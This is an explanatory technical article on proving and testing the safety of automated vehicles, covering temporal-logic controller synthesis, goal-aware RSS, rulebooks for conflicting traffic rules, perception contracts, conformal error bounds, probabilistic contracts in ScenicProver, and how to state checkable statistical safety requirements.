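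In the three-part example, a person designed the controller and others checked it. In reactive synthesis, software computes a controller from the requirements and the assumptions, or reports that none exists. Engineers write the requirements and assumptions in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. $\Box p$ means that $p$ is true at every step, and $\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is true now or at some later step. $\Box\Diamond p$ means that $p$ is true infinitely often.

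For unrestricted temporal logic, the computation can take impractically long even for short specifications. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted form called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1":

$$\Big(\theta^e \wedge \Box\rho^e \wedge \bigwedge_i \Box\Diamond J^e_i\Big) \rightarrow \Big(\theta^s \wedge \Box\rho^s \wedge \bigwedge_j \Box\Diamond J^s_j\Big)$$

The left side is the assumptions about the environment, and the right side is the requirements on the system. On each side, $\theta$ describes the initial state, $\rho$ describes what must be true at every step, and each $J$ is a condition that must keep recurring. According to *Spectra* (2019), which presents a specification language based on GR(1), this form covers most of the well-known patterns in temporal-logic specifications.

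A small example uses a single-lane road divided into squares. At each step, first the lead car and then the follower either moves or stays put.

| | Assumption about the lead car | Requirement on the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Start ($\theta$) | It is two squares ahead | It is standing still |
| Every step ($\rho$) | It stays put or moves one square forward | It never enters the lead car's square |
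| Recurring ($J$) | It keeps moving forward again | It keeps moving forward again |

One solution is to move whenever the lead car is at least two squares ahead and wait otherwise. No solution would exist without the recurring assumption, because the lead car could park permanently.

The software finds such a solution by treating the specification as a game between the environment and the system, a view that *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) sets out. It first marks every state in which the cars have collided. Then it marks every state from which the environment can force the game into a marked state, whatever the controller does, and repeats this until it finds no more. If the follower rolls one more square after it begins to brake, the software marks the state in which the follower is moving and the lead car is one square ahead. From two squares away the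 follower can still stop, so the marking ends there, and two squares is the minimum following distance for this road. The software needs further loops for the recurring conditions, but the running time grows at most with the square of the size of the game.

Because of the arrow in the formula, the specification no longer restricts the controller if the environment violates the assumptions about it, as *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) points out. A controller can therefore meet its specification by making the environment violate those assumptions. Suppose a car has to cross a one-lane bridge, an oncoming van is on it, and the engineers assume that the van will eventually leave. They intend the car to wait. But the car could also park across the end of the bridge so that the van can't get off. The assumption is then false,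 which makes the whole formula true, so the car has met its specification without crossing.

The simplest remedy is to add a requirement that rules out the trick, such as keeping the end of the bridge clear, but this works only for tricks that engineers foresee. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) offers a general remedy, an algorithm that accepts only controllers that always leave the environment a way to fulfil its recurring assumptions. Its running time grows at the same rate as that of ordinary GR(1) synthesis. The algorithm doesn't help when the environment breaks an assumption by itself, for instance when the lead car reverses. Engineers would then want the follower to do the best it can, and they have to specify what that means.

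### Goal-aware RSS

Ordinary RSS has a similar gap, because its rules specify how a car should avoid collisions but not how it should reach a goal. A car that has to pull over on a highway can obey RSS by braking in its lane whenever traffic becomes difficult, and never reach the hard shoulder. *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic* (Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues, 2022) extends RSS so that its rules guarantee reaching a goal as well as avoiding collisions. Until then, RSS had covered only simple situations, such as following a car on a road without intersections, according to Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII, 2022).

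The extension uses program logic, which computer scientists developed to prove that software does what it should. Its statements have the form

$$\{P\}\ \alpha\ \{Q\} : S$$

The formula $\{P\}\,\alpha\,\{Q\}:S$ means that if condition $P$ is true when the car begins manoeuvre $\alpha$, then the manoeuvre ends, $Q$ is true at the end, and the safety condition $S$ is true throughout. Under one rule of the logic, $\{P\}\,\alpha\,\{Q\}:S$ and $\{Q\}\,\beta\,\{R\}:S$ together imply that the car can do $\alpha$ and then $\beta$, starting from $P$ and ending in $R$, with $S$ true throughout. To pull over, for example, the car might have to speed up, change lanes twice and stop at a given point. Engineers can work backwards from the stop, determining at each step what must be true for the rest to succeed. The car can then check the condition they derived for the first step to see whether it can start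 pulling over.

The proof for pulling over assumes that the other cars keep a constant speed, which they often don't. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a fallback. It splits the safety condition into an assumption and a guarantee, and proves two results about the same controller. If the other cars keep their speed, the car reaches the stopping point without a collision. If they change speed, the controller switches to ordinary RSS, and the proof shows only that the car avoids a collision, as long as nobody drives into it from behind.

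In simulations with a research planner from Mazda, there were no collisions. The automated car always reached the stopping point when the other cars didn't brake, and sometimes when they did. In one run, another car braked for half a second while the automated car was speeding up to change lanes. The automated car braked too, then resumed its plan and merged ahead of a third car. In another run, the braking lasted two seconds, and the automated car merged behind the third car instead.

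A simpler example by Eberhart and colleagues shows why the assumptions need careful reading. A car follows another towards a target. If the lead car stays above a minimum speed, the follower reaches the target, and otherwise it stops safely. But even the safe stop assumes that the lead car brakes at less than the follower's comfortable braking rate. Ordinary RSS allows the lead car to brake much harder.

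In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) apply program logic to a car turning right across oncoming traffic in Japan, where people drive on the left. The turning car and an oncoming car both have a green light. The researchers asked when the turning car can safely respond to danger by braking as hard as it can, since it might stop in the oncoming car's path. They modelled each car separately, with its position, speed and reaction time, and their software combined the models. The software then worked backwards from the collisions to a condition on the starting positions and speeds. This took a couple of minutes, with some hints from the researchers.

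They checked the condition on 2,916 combinations of starting positions and speeds, simulating each with eight different accelerations of the oncoming car. None of the 2,296 combinations that satisfied the condition led to a collision. Of the 620 that didn't, 558 led to a collision in at least one simulation, so the condition rejected only 62 that appeared to be safe. That is a good result for a condition that has to cover every acceleration in the model. But the simulations rely on the proof's main assumption about the oncoming driver, which is that the driver brakes 0.3 seconds after seeing the other car in the way, and a distracted driver may not react that quickly.

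*On-the-Fly Proof-Based Verification of Reachability in Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (Rivière, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) builds on goal-aware RSS to prove on the fly that a controller can reach its goal.

### A proof for whole journeys

Goal-aware RSS needs a new derivation for each manoeuvre. Bozga and Sifakis (2024), in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems*, aim instead to cover any journey with a few policies. They sort every situation a car can meet into three types. On an open road the car follows whatever is ahead, at a merge it joins a road or lane where others have priority, and at a crossing its route intersects another. Overtaking consists of two merges, one out of the lane and one back into it.

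At a merge or crossing, each policy has two phases. In the first, the car approaches so that it can always stop before the sign or light. In the second, it goes through as fast as it safely can. It may switch to the second phase only when a clearance condition is true. At a yield sign, the condition is

$$V_a\,t + B(V_a) \le d_a$$

where $d_a$ is the distance of the nearest car on the priority road from the junction, $V_a$ is the speed limit there, $t$ is the time the waiting car needs to get clear, and $B(V_a)$ is the distance needed to brake from $V_a$ to a standstill. With a limit of 50 km/h, four seconds to get clear and braking at 3.4 m/s², the approaching car must be at least 84 metres away. If the waiting car sees nobody, it has to assume that a car is approaching at the speed limit from the edge of its view. This is safe, but if a building limits the view to 60 metres, the condition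 never becomes true and the car waits forever.

The other policies work the same way. At a traffic light, the car enters on green only if it would reach the junction before a yellow light ended and leave before the cross traffic got a green. At an all-way stop, cars go in order of arrival.

Bozga and Sifakis's main theorem is that if all the cars start in a safe state, they never collide and always obey the traffic rules in the model. The proof gives each car a free space, the stretch of its route that it may use at that moment. In a safe state, no two free spaces overlap and each car can stop within its own. During one time step, every car stays inside its free space, so none collide. Bozga and Sifakis then show that the new free spaces don't overlap either, so the same argument applies to the next step. Each car relies on the others, but only on what they have done so far, so this circular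 dependence doesn't invalidate the proof. Each car determines its own free space from what it can see, whereas in their earlier *Correct by Design Coordination of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2022), a central program assigned the free spaces.

The theorem holds however hard the car ahead brakes, because each car keeps enough distance to stop by the current position of the car ahead. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs at least 75 metres to do this, whereas 34 metres were enough when the lead car's braking had a limit.

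Bozga and Sifakis list four more assumptions, which they call mild:

- Junctions and merges are far enough apart that a car never sees two at once.
- A car's view never shrinks from one moment to the next, and a car at the entrance to a junction sees all of it.
- Speed limits are well separated and never rise on the way to a junction.
- The controller updates often enough, for instance every 200 milliseconds or faster if the lowest speed limit is 5 km/h.

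The last two conditions are easy to arrange or check. But many city streets violate the first, and a bus that pulls up alongside and blocks the view violates the second. Like the "utopia" result for RSS, the theorem requires every vehicle to follow the policies, so it doesn't cover a road shared with human drivers who sometimes break the rules. Bozga and Sifakis left U-turns, parking and simulator tests for later.

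Sifakis has since worked on testing as well. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists an October 2026 paper in which Li, Sifakis, Yan and Zhang test four openly available autopilots in critical configurations to find their weak points.

### When requirements conflict

All these methods assume that the car can meet all its requirements at once. If it can't, synthesis reports that no controller exists, which is correct but of little use to a car already on the road. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives the example of a car that must cross a line to avoid an obstacle.

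Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed rulebooks for this problem in 2019. A rulebook is a set of ranked rules. For every path the car could take, each rule assigns a number that is zero if the path obeys the rule and grows with the severity of the violation. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, it violates some higher-ranked rule less.

Suppose a car cuts in just ahead of the follower and brakes hard:

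| Option | Speed at impact | Time across the solid line | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | 4 m/s | 0 s | 8 m/s² |
| Swerve late | 0 | 2 s | 6 m/s² |
| Swerve early | 0 | 3 s | 3 m/s² |

If avoiding collisions ranks first, both swerves are better than staying in the lane. If the rule about the line ranks above comfort, swerving late is best. Censi and colleagues also allow two rules to be left unranked relative to each other. If the rules about the line and comfort are left this way, neither swerve is better than the other, and the car may choose either.

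The right ranking can depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for automated driving, sorts rules into groups, such as safety, keeping to the road layout and passenger comfort, so engineers can reorder whole groups. For an ambulance on duty, making progress can rank above keeping to the road layout, so it can temporarily drive against traffic.

A strict ranking also has the drawback that the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any loss on the lower ones. If the top rule were to minimise the probability of a collision, the car would never leave its parking space. Engineers can avoid this by counting violations below some threshold as zero, but then they have to choose the threshold.

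Planners must also find the best path quickly. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) tests a method on five fully ranked rules, with avoiding collisions at the top and staying in the lane at the bottom. The method tied with an older one in 117 of 150 ordinary scenarios. It found a better path, as judged by the ranking, in 13 of 15 versions of a scenario in which another car cuts in. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) builds rulebooks into a controller that runs in real time.

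Some conflicts arise only because the car plans too late. In an example from *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a car is overtaking a long truck when it comes to a no-overtaking sign. It has no room to move back, so it has to break a rule. The paper's planner looks further ahead so that the car returns to the right lane in time, and it uses a ranking only for the conflicts that remain.

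Rankings can also be part of a contract. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Profiles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes that each automated car guarantee to follow one fixed ranking and assume that other drivers follow any of several rankings that all put safety first. This assumption allows for drivers who sometimes break the law. If another driver's priorities fall outside the assumed set, the contract provides no guarantee.

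### Scale, perception and assumptions

Synthesis works best on small models. Five cars that can each be in 100 positions and travel at five speeds have about 31 trillion combined states, even without pedestrians. Software can process many states at once, but Bozga and Sifakis still judge that the amount of computation limits the practical value of synthesis. Contracts avoid some of this computation by dividing the problem, but people have to write them. Pinto and colleagues found writing them slow even for a taxiing aircraft, and a failed check was hard to trace to the requirement that caused it. They also had no method for proving that a whole journey succeeds when the aircraft repeatedly uses the same capability, such as moving to a point and stopping.

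Learned perception is a more basic obstacle. Like RSS, the proof by Bozga and Sifakis leaves perception to a separate module and assumes that its output is correct. In the three-part car, safety depends on the promise that the estimate is within 1 metre of the true gap, and nobody knows how to prove this for a neural network on every image a camera might record. Pinto and colleagues conclude that a perfect implementation may be impossible for tasks such as recognising objects, and call for contracts with probabilities. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a compromise between systems built from explicit rules, which are often easier to verify, and learned ones, which usually scale better.

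A car that is safe by construction is safe only within its model, even with perfect perception. Like the two-car model, Bozga and Sifakis's model doesn't represent rolling road blocks. Their car could overtake the police car if there were room in the next lane, and the theorem would still be true.

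## How do hybrid approaches combine proofs with test results?

Although engineers can't prove that a neural network's distance estimate is always as accurate as the three-part car requires, they can test how often it is. Hybrid approaches combine parts that engineers have proved correct with parts that are learned or only tested, and work out what follows for the whole vehicle. (In control engineering, a "hybrid system" is something else, a model with both continuous and discrete change.)

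### Why nobody can specify "recognise a pedestrian"

To prove that a program detects every pedestrian, engineers would need a formula that determines, for any image, whether it shows a pedestrian and where. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for specifying perception with simulators, points out that finding such a formula would already solve the problem, because the formula could serve as the detector. The inputs are also hard to describe, because any grid of numbers between 0 and 255 is technically an image, but very few such grids look like a street. In a simulator, engineers know the right answer because they place the pedestrians themselves, but "pedestrian" then means whatever the simulator draws as one.

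Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying precisely what the whole vehicle must do, such as keep a minimum distance from every object, without mentioning any learned component. For the component itself, they think an approximate specification inferred from its behaviour is good enough for testing. The toolkit in *VERIFAI* (2019) follows this approach by running perception in the closed loop and checking only the requirement on the whole system. Failing to detect a car therefore counts as a failure only if the vehicle then breaks that requirement.

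The team that builds the perception software still needs to know how well the software must perform. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, observe that safety arguments for automated driving state requirements on the vehicle, while those for perception state the performance of a component, with no argument connecting the two. They provide a template for that connecting argument. The connection isn't obvious, because the same detection rate can be safe or dangerous. A detector that misses 5% of cars for only one video frame each may do no harm, but one that never detects a particular 5% of cars will eventually cause a crash.

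Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue for a hybrid design. Traditional safety engineering assumes that the requirements are clear from the start and that engineers can break them down into requirements on components, which Sifakis and Harel consider unrealistic for autonomous systems. They also reject systems that learn everything from sensor data to steering, because nobody can explain what such systems do. They would instead use neural networks for perception and conventional models for choosing goals and planning manoeuvres. Engineers could then apply "relative verification", proving the conventional parts correct on the assumption that the learned parts are correct too. Sifakis and Harel call this the best verification possible for such a mixture, but add that someone must first define correctness for a learned part, presumably in terms of probabilities.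 They see simulation and testing as the only feasible method for the system as a whole.

Relative verification needs an interface between the vehicle's learned and conventional parts. A single network that turns pixels into steering commands has no distance estimate for engineers to make assumptions about. Engineers can still test the vehicle against its overall requirement, but they can't replace any of the tests with a proof about the controller.

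An early attempt combined proofs and test results at an interface. *Architecture-based Hybrid Approach to Verify Safety-critical Automotive System Functions* (Aniculaesei, Vorwald and colleagues, 2021) examined a carmaker's software for estimating speed. The software counts wheel rotations, so it needs the circumference of the tyres, which changes with temperature and road conditions. The displayed speed must never be below the true speed, and the researchers worked backwards through the software from this requirement to find the range in which the estimated circumference had to lie. They then used assumptions about the sensors, checked against road-test data, to estimate the worst values that could occur. The first version of the software failed. The carmaker made changes that included limiting the effect of poor satellite reception, and the second version met the requirement "with a confidence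 level of 95%".

In a simpler example from the same paper, an input stays within its assumed range 75% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the requirement holds with 75% confidence. Their "confidence" therefore seems to be the probability that the assumptions about the inputs hold. It doesn't account for the possibility that the engineers estimated this probability from too little data.

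### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies how far a learned component's output may differ from the truth. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function $M$ that assigns to each true state $x$ a set $M(x)$ of permitted outputs. Let $h(x,e)$ be the output of perception in state $x$ and environmental conditions $e$, such as fog. Let $g$ be the controller, and let $f$ give the next state. For a set $R$ of safe states and a range $E'$ of conditions, the contract must satisfy

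$$\text{Conformance:}\quad h(x,e) \in M(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in R,\ e \in E'$$

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad f(x, g(y)) \in R \ \text{ for all } x \in R,\ y \in M(x)$$

Suppose the contract for the following car allows a 10% error, so that at a true gap of 60 metres the estimate may be anything from 54 to 66 metres. Correctness means that from any safe state, the car's next state is also safe, whichever permitted estimate the controller receives. Engineers can prove this without looking at any images. Conformance means that the network's estimates are within 10% in all the listed conditions, which engineers can only test.

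On the road, the car has an estimate of the gap but not its true value, so Miao and colleagues use the contract to work out which true gaps are consistent with the estimate. If the estimate is 60 metres, the true gap could be anything from 54.5 to 66.7 metres, and the controller acts as if it were 54.5, the riskiest value. They prove that a car corrected in this way stays safe if the network conforms to the contract, the controller is safe with perfect perception, and any action that keeps a riskier state safe also keeps a less risky one safe. Braking for a car ahead usually meets the last condition, but it might not if another car is close behind.

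Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, with one network detecting the car ahead and another detecting the lane. They trained a further network on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states to produce, for each estimate, a set of states that could have led to it, rather than relying on a simple rule like "within 10%". They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With learned perception, it completed only nine, all in clear weather, and in the other 45 it hit the car ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and the corrected runs took on average only 2.8% longer than those with perfect perception.

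In the 12 scenarios that remained unsafe, the true state was at some point outside the set that the network produced, so the theorem didn't apply. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, while the theorem requires 100%. The results also depended heavily on the steering controller:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Of these, safe with correction |
|---|---|---|
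| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic steering | 15 | 15 |

All three used the same perception and the same correction. One possible explanation is that each controller takes the car through different states, and the network's sets are less reliable in some states than in others. If so, a perception contract that passes its tests with one controller may fail with another. The method recovered 73% of scenarios, but this figure doesn't predict how often it would work on real roads, because Miao and colleagues chose five kinds of extreme weather.

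### Error bounds from data

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding how large an error to allow. Suppose engineers record 99 drives, note the largest distance error in each, and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the next drive takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among the others. The probability that it is no larger than the 95th recorded error is therefore at least 95%. For $N$ recorded errors and an allowed failure probability $\alpha$, the bound is the recorded error at position

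$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

in the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It does require the drives to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and distribution shift violates this.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of drives the engineers might have recorded. With 99 drives, about one set in forty would give a bound that covers fewer than 90% of future drives. Larger sets reduce this variation.

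A single bound for the whole drive has to cover its worst moment, which can make it too loose to be useful. Engineers could instead set a bound for each time step. But to be 95% sure that all the bounds hold over 200 steps, they would have to limit the failure probability to 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 recorded drives. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, use the fact that errors often depend on the vehicle's state, such as its position or speed, more than on the time. They divide the possible states into regions $S_1, \dots, S_M$. For each region, they take the largest error of each recorded run while it was in that region, and calculate a bound $\eta_i$ that fails with probability at most $\alpha_i$. The probability that at least one of several events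 happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{every error stays within the bound for its region}) \ge 1 - \sum_i \alpha_i$$

A reachability analysis then uses these bounds in a proof that works with sets of states. Software calculates a set containing every state the vehicle could reach in one step from any possible starting state, given any perception error up to the bound for its region. It repeats this for each further step. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state and the failure probabilities add up to 5%, the vehicle stays safe throughout the run with a probability of at least 95%. Only the error bounds are statistical, and the rest is a worst-case proof based on known equations of motion.

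Software also chooses the borders of the regions and divides the 5% among the regions. It gives priority to regions that the vehicle visits often and to the first few steps, because uncertainty from early steps grows with each later step. Geng and colleagues use one set of runs to choose the borders and another to set the bounds, because bounds set on the same runs could be too optimistic.

They tried the method on two systems, with 4,000 recorded runs of each. The first, Mountain Car, is a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. A network estimates the car's position from images, which the researchers blurred. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses a laser scanner to take a corner. Each run of the racing car lasts 50 steps, or five seconds. The table compares their best results with those of an earlier method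 that varies the bounds over time, and smaller sets mean a more precise proof.

| | Bounds by region | Bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of the sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain Car: test runs within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: total area of the sets | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Racing car: verified distance from the wall | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
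| Racing car: test runs within the error bounds | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the sets were 21% smaller but took five times as long to calculate, because a set that crosses a border between regions splits into branches that the software must follow separately. With only two regions, the method did much worse than the older one. For the racing car, the two methods were almost equal. A 95% guarantee for a single five-second corner allows the car to leave the calculated sets at up to one corner in twenty.

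*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) instead replaces the real perception with a learned surrogate that generates observations from the vehicle's state and random inputs, then calculates bounds on everything the surrogate can produce. This brings perception into the proof, but the proof holds only for the surrogate. Geng and colleagues question whether learned generative models are valid substitutes for the real environment.

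### Contracts that hold with a probability

Geng and colleagues verify a single control loop whose motion they can write as equations. A whole car has many components, and the evidence for them comes in different forms, such as test results, proofs and suppliers' data sheets. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for combining such evidence. Engineers describe the environment in the Scenic language, which gives each possible scene a probability, and attach contracts to the components. Each contract also has a probability $p$ and a confidence $c$, meaning that, with confidence $c$, at least a share $p$ of all runs satisfy the contract. A run that breaks the contract's assumption counts as satisfying it, as with ordinary contracts.

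ScenicProver accepts three kinds of evidence. Engineers can test a component in simulation, and the tool calculates $p$ from the number of runs that passed, using a standard method for confidence bounds on a success rate. They can also write a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, which gives $p = 1$. Or they can assume a contract and enter the numbers themselves, for example when a sensor's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy. The tool prints the complete argument as a tree so a regulator can see which parts are proved, tested or assumed.

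Suppose perception satisfies its contract with probability at least $p_1$, and the brakes satisfy theirs with probability at least $p_2$. Perception then fails in at most a share $1-p_1$ of the runs, and the brakes in at most $1-p_2$. Even if the failures never coincide, at least one of the two fails in at most $(1-p_1)+(1-p_2)$ of the runs. The probability that both satisfy their contracts is therefore at least

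$$1 - (1-p_1) - (1-p_2) = p_1 + p_2 - 1$$

This conclusion is valid only if both $p_1$ and $p_2$ are correct lower bounds. The first is correct with probability at least $c_1$ and the second with probability at least $c_2$. If the evidence for one is independent of the evidence for the other, both are correct with probability at least $c_1 c_2$. The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of components grows:

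| Components, each at 99% with 99.9% confidence | Guaranteed for all together | If failures were independent | Combined confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 90% | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 50% | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 100 | nothing | 36.6% | 90.5% |

To guarantee 99% for a system of ten components, engineers would need 99.9% for each.

The same rule applies when two contracts describe the same component. If one contract refines another, its probability and confidence carry over to the weaker contract unchanged. Vin and colleagues also introduce a new operation, the weak merge, which lets engineers treat different conditions separately. Suppose a contract holds with probability $p_1$ in dry weather, another holds with probability $p_2$ in all other weather, and a share $q$ of the scenes is dry. If both contracts have the same guarantee, it then holds overall with probability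 at least

$$q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_2$$

If engineers have proved the dry case, $p_1$ is 1. ScenicProver draws scenes at random, counts each dry one as a success without simulating it, and simulates the rest. This saves computing time only if the tool can determine from the start of a scene which case applies. It could not do so if rain began halfway through a run.

### Emergency braking and a drone

Vin and colleagues applied ScenicProver to a simplified emergency braking system, which must keep a car more than 5 metres behind the one ahead. The contract includes the assumption that the follower starts from a standstill, more than a set distance behind the lead car. It also excludes a lead car that stops instantly, by assuming that the lead car never loses speed faster than the follower does under full braking.

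The follower measures distance with a radar, a laser sensor and a learned camera system, and uses the median of the three readings. The researchers assumed that the manufacturers guarantee the radar to within 10 centimetres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide, and the laser to within 10 centimetres if there is no rain or snow. The camera has no guarantee. When both conditions are met, at least two of the three readings are accurate. The median falls within the range of those two, so it is accurate too, however wrong the camera is. The researchers proved this in Lean. The proof covered 35% of the scenes, and they tested perception in the other 65%.

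They also proved in Lean that the controller brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short, and that the contracts together imply the 5-metre requirement. For the brakes, they assumed a 99% probability of the expected slowdown, with 99.9% confidence. These are the results after eight hours of simulation:

| | Tests in all scenes | Proof for 35%, tests for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Valid simulated runs | 3,594 | 3,643 |
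| Runs with a distance error above 10 cm | 220 (6.1%) | 197 (5.4%) |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |
| Confidence | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The bottom two rows follow from the rules. For the combined method, 95.59% + 99% − 100% = 94.59%, and 99.9% × 99.9% ≈ 99.8%. Vin and colleagues report that the combined method gave a better bound after 15 minutes than tests alone gave after eight hours.

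Vin and colleagues describe the first column of this comparison as testing the whole system, but their published output shows that these tests checked only whether the distance estimate was accurate. The tool then added the same assumption about the brakes. A direct test of the whole system would count a run as a failure only if the car came within 5 metres of the one ahead. Since a distance error of 11 centimetres often does no harm, such a test might have given a higher bound than either column.

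The error rates are also inconsistent. If the estimate is always accurate in the 35% of scenes that the proof covers, and wrong in 5.4% of the others, it should be wrong in about 3.5% of all scenes, but the tests in all scenes found 6.1%. The gap is too large to be chance, and the paper doesn't explain it. The estimate may have been wrong in about 7% of the scenes covered by the proof. In that case, the simulated radar or laser sometimes broke its assumed guarantee, and the 94.59% doesn't follow. Or the two sets of tests may have differed in some other way. Most of the gain depends on what caused the gap, because 2.55 of the 3.04 percentage points come from a lower error rate and the rest from more precise statistics.

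The second study, of a drone that flies along a wall in wind, is a cleaner comparison because the researchers tested the whole drone directly. The drone must stay more than 1 metre from the wall and the floor, and it must move closer when it is far from either. A proof based on assumed guarantees for the sensors and the flight controls covered the 53% of scenes with good satellite reception and limited wind. In eight hours, neither method found a failure. With almost the same number of simulated runs, testing alone gave a lower bound of 99.61% on the probability of meeting the requirements, and the combined method gave 99.81%, both at 99.9% confidence. The combined method did better because it relied on tests for only the other 47% of scenes. The tests limited the failure rate in those scenes to 0.4%, which amounts to at most 0.19% of all scenes.

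Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the braking system by hand, which took a long time. For the drone, the AI system Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Engineers don't have to trust Claude Code to get the proofs right, because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks the proofs. But Lean can't check whether a contract matches what the engineers meant.

### Shared causes and shared evidence

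Heavy rain can blind a camera and lengthen the braking distance at the same time, so two components may fail together. The bound $p_1+p_2-1$ remains valid because it counts such a run as two failures, which can only lower the result. Multiplying the probabilities would require a further assumption. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which is about chains of AI agents that hand work to one another, examines an earlier rule for combining their reliability. That rule holds only if the second agent's chance of success doesn't depend on whether the first succeeded, given a correct handover. For a car with ten components at 99%, avoiding such an assumption lowers the guarantee only from 90.4% to 90%.

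Both probabilities must still refer to the same mix of scenes. If a supplier measures a 99% success rate for the brakes on a dry track, engineers can't combine that figure with the result of a perception test that includes rain.

Multiplying confidences requires independence, which Vin and colleagues state as an assumption. However, they point out that a single simulated run can provide evidence for several contracts. An unusually easy set of runs could then make several components at once look better than they are. Engineers can avoid this problem by adding the probabilities of error here too, which gives a confidence of $c_1+c_2-1$. For two bounds at 99.9%, this is 99.8%, practically the same as the product.

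Neither calculation corrects for an inaccurate simulator. The confidence level accounts only for the chance that the randomly drawn scenes are unrepresentative. If the simulated rain is too faint, tests in it will overestimate how well the camera performs, and running more of them won't correct this. Vin and colleagues say their results are valid for the simulated system and leave the gap between simulation and road to future work.

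### How far is 94.59% from a safe car?

A lower bound of 94.59% means the car could come too close to another in up to 5.41% of scenes, or about one in 18. This isn't a crash rate, since a car that comes within 5 metres of another may still stop in time. Nor is it an estimate for any real car, because the researchers built frequent failures into the simulated sensors. But it gives a rough idea of how much improvement is still needed.

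Leahy and colleagues give fewer than one accident per million hours as an example of a statistical requirement. If a car meets one such braking scene per hour and every failure causes an accident, the car may fail in at most one scene in a million. To show this with 99.9% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about 6.9 million simulated runs without a failure. At the braking study's simulation speed, these runs would take one computer about 21 months.

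A proof that covers 35% of the scenes reduces the number of runs to about 4.5 million, which is still a problem of the same scale. If the proof covered 99.9% of the scenes, about 6,900 runs in the remaining 0.1% would be enough, and the same computer could finish them in less than a day. The proof's assumptions would then have to be just as reliable. A radar that breaks its 10-centimetre guarantee in one scene in a thousand would make little difference to a bound of 94.59%, but it could cause a thousand times as many failures as a limit of one in a million allows. Engineers would therefore need far stronger evidence about the sensors than the manufacturer's guarantee, but they could collect it by testing the sensors separately, without simulating the whole car.

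## What must a statistical requirement say to be checkable?

A checkable statistical requirement must specify the event to count, the unit of exposure (such as miles, hours or trips), the population of conditions, the threshold, the confidence level, and the rule for stopping the test. The common promise that autonomous vehicles will be "safer than a human driver" cannot be tested because it leaves choices such as the event and the unit open. One engineer might count deaths per mile and another dents per trip, and they could reach opposite conclusions from the same records.

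### From a slogan to a test

For the following car, the slogan becomes "the car is safer than a human driver when it follows other cars". Waymo publishes data that can help fill in the blanks, comparing the crashes of its driverless taxis with those of human drivers in the same cities. In the release covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026, the difference depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo's cars were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and in 82% fewer with any injury. For front-to-rear crashes with an injury, which matter most for the following car, the reduction is only 48%. Even this event doesn't quite match "never hit the car ahead", because Waymo's figure includes both crashes where its car hit the one ahead and crashes where another vehicle hit its car from behind.

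The crash rates of human drivers and driverless cars must also be in the same unit. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. A driverless car that crashes once in 100 miles has the same record as each of these drivers, yet it looks twice as dangerous if engineers compare it with the rate of one crash in 200 miles. Waymo, which gives this example, puts the American rate for 2022 at 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

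Whether a car is safer than human drivers can depend on which drivers it is compared with. Waymo estimates that human drivers are in 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A car with a rate of 3 in both cities would be safer than human drivers in San Francisco but more dangerous than those in Phoenix.

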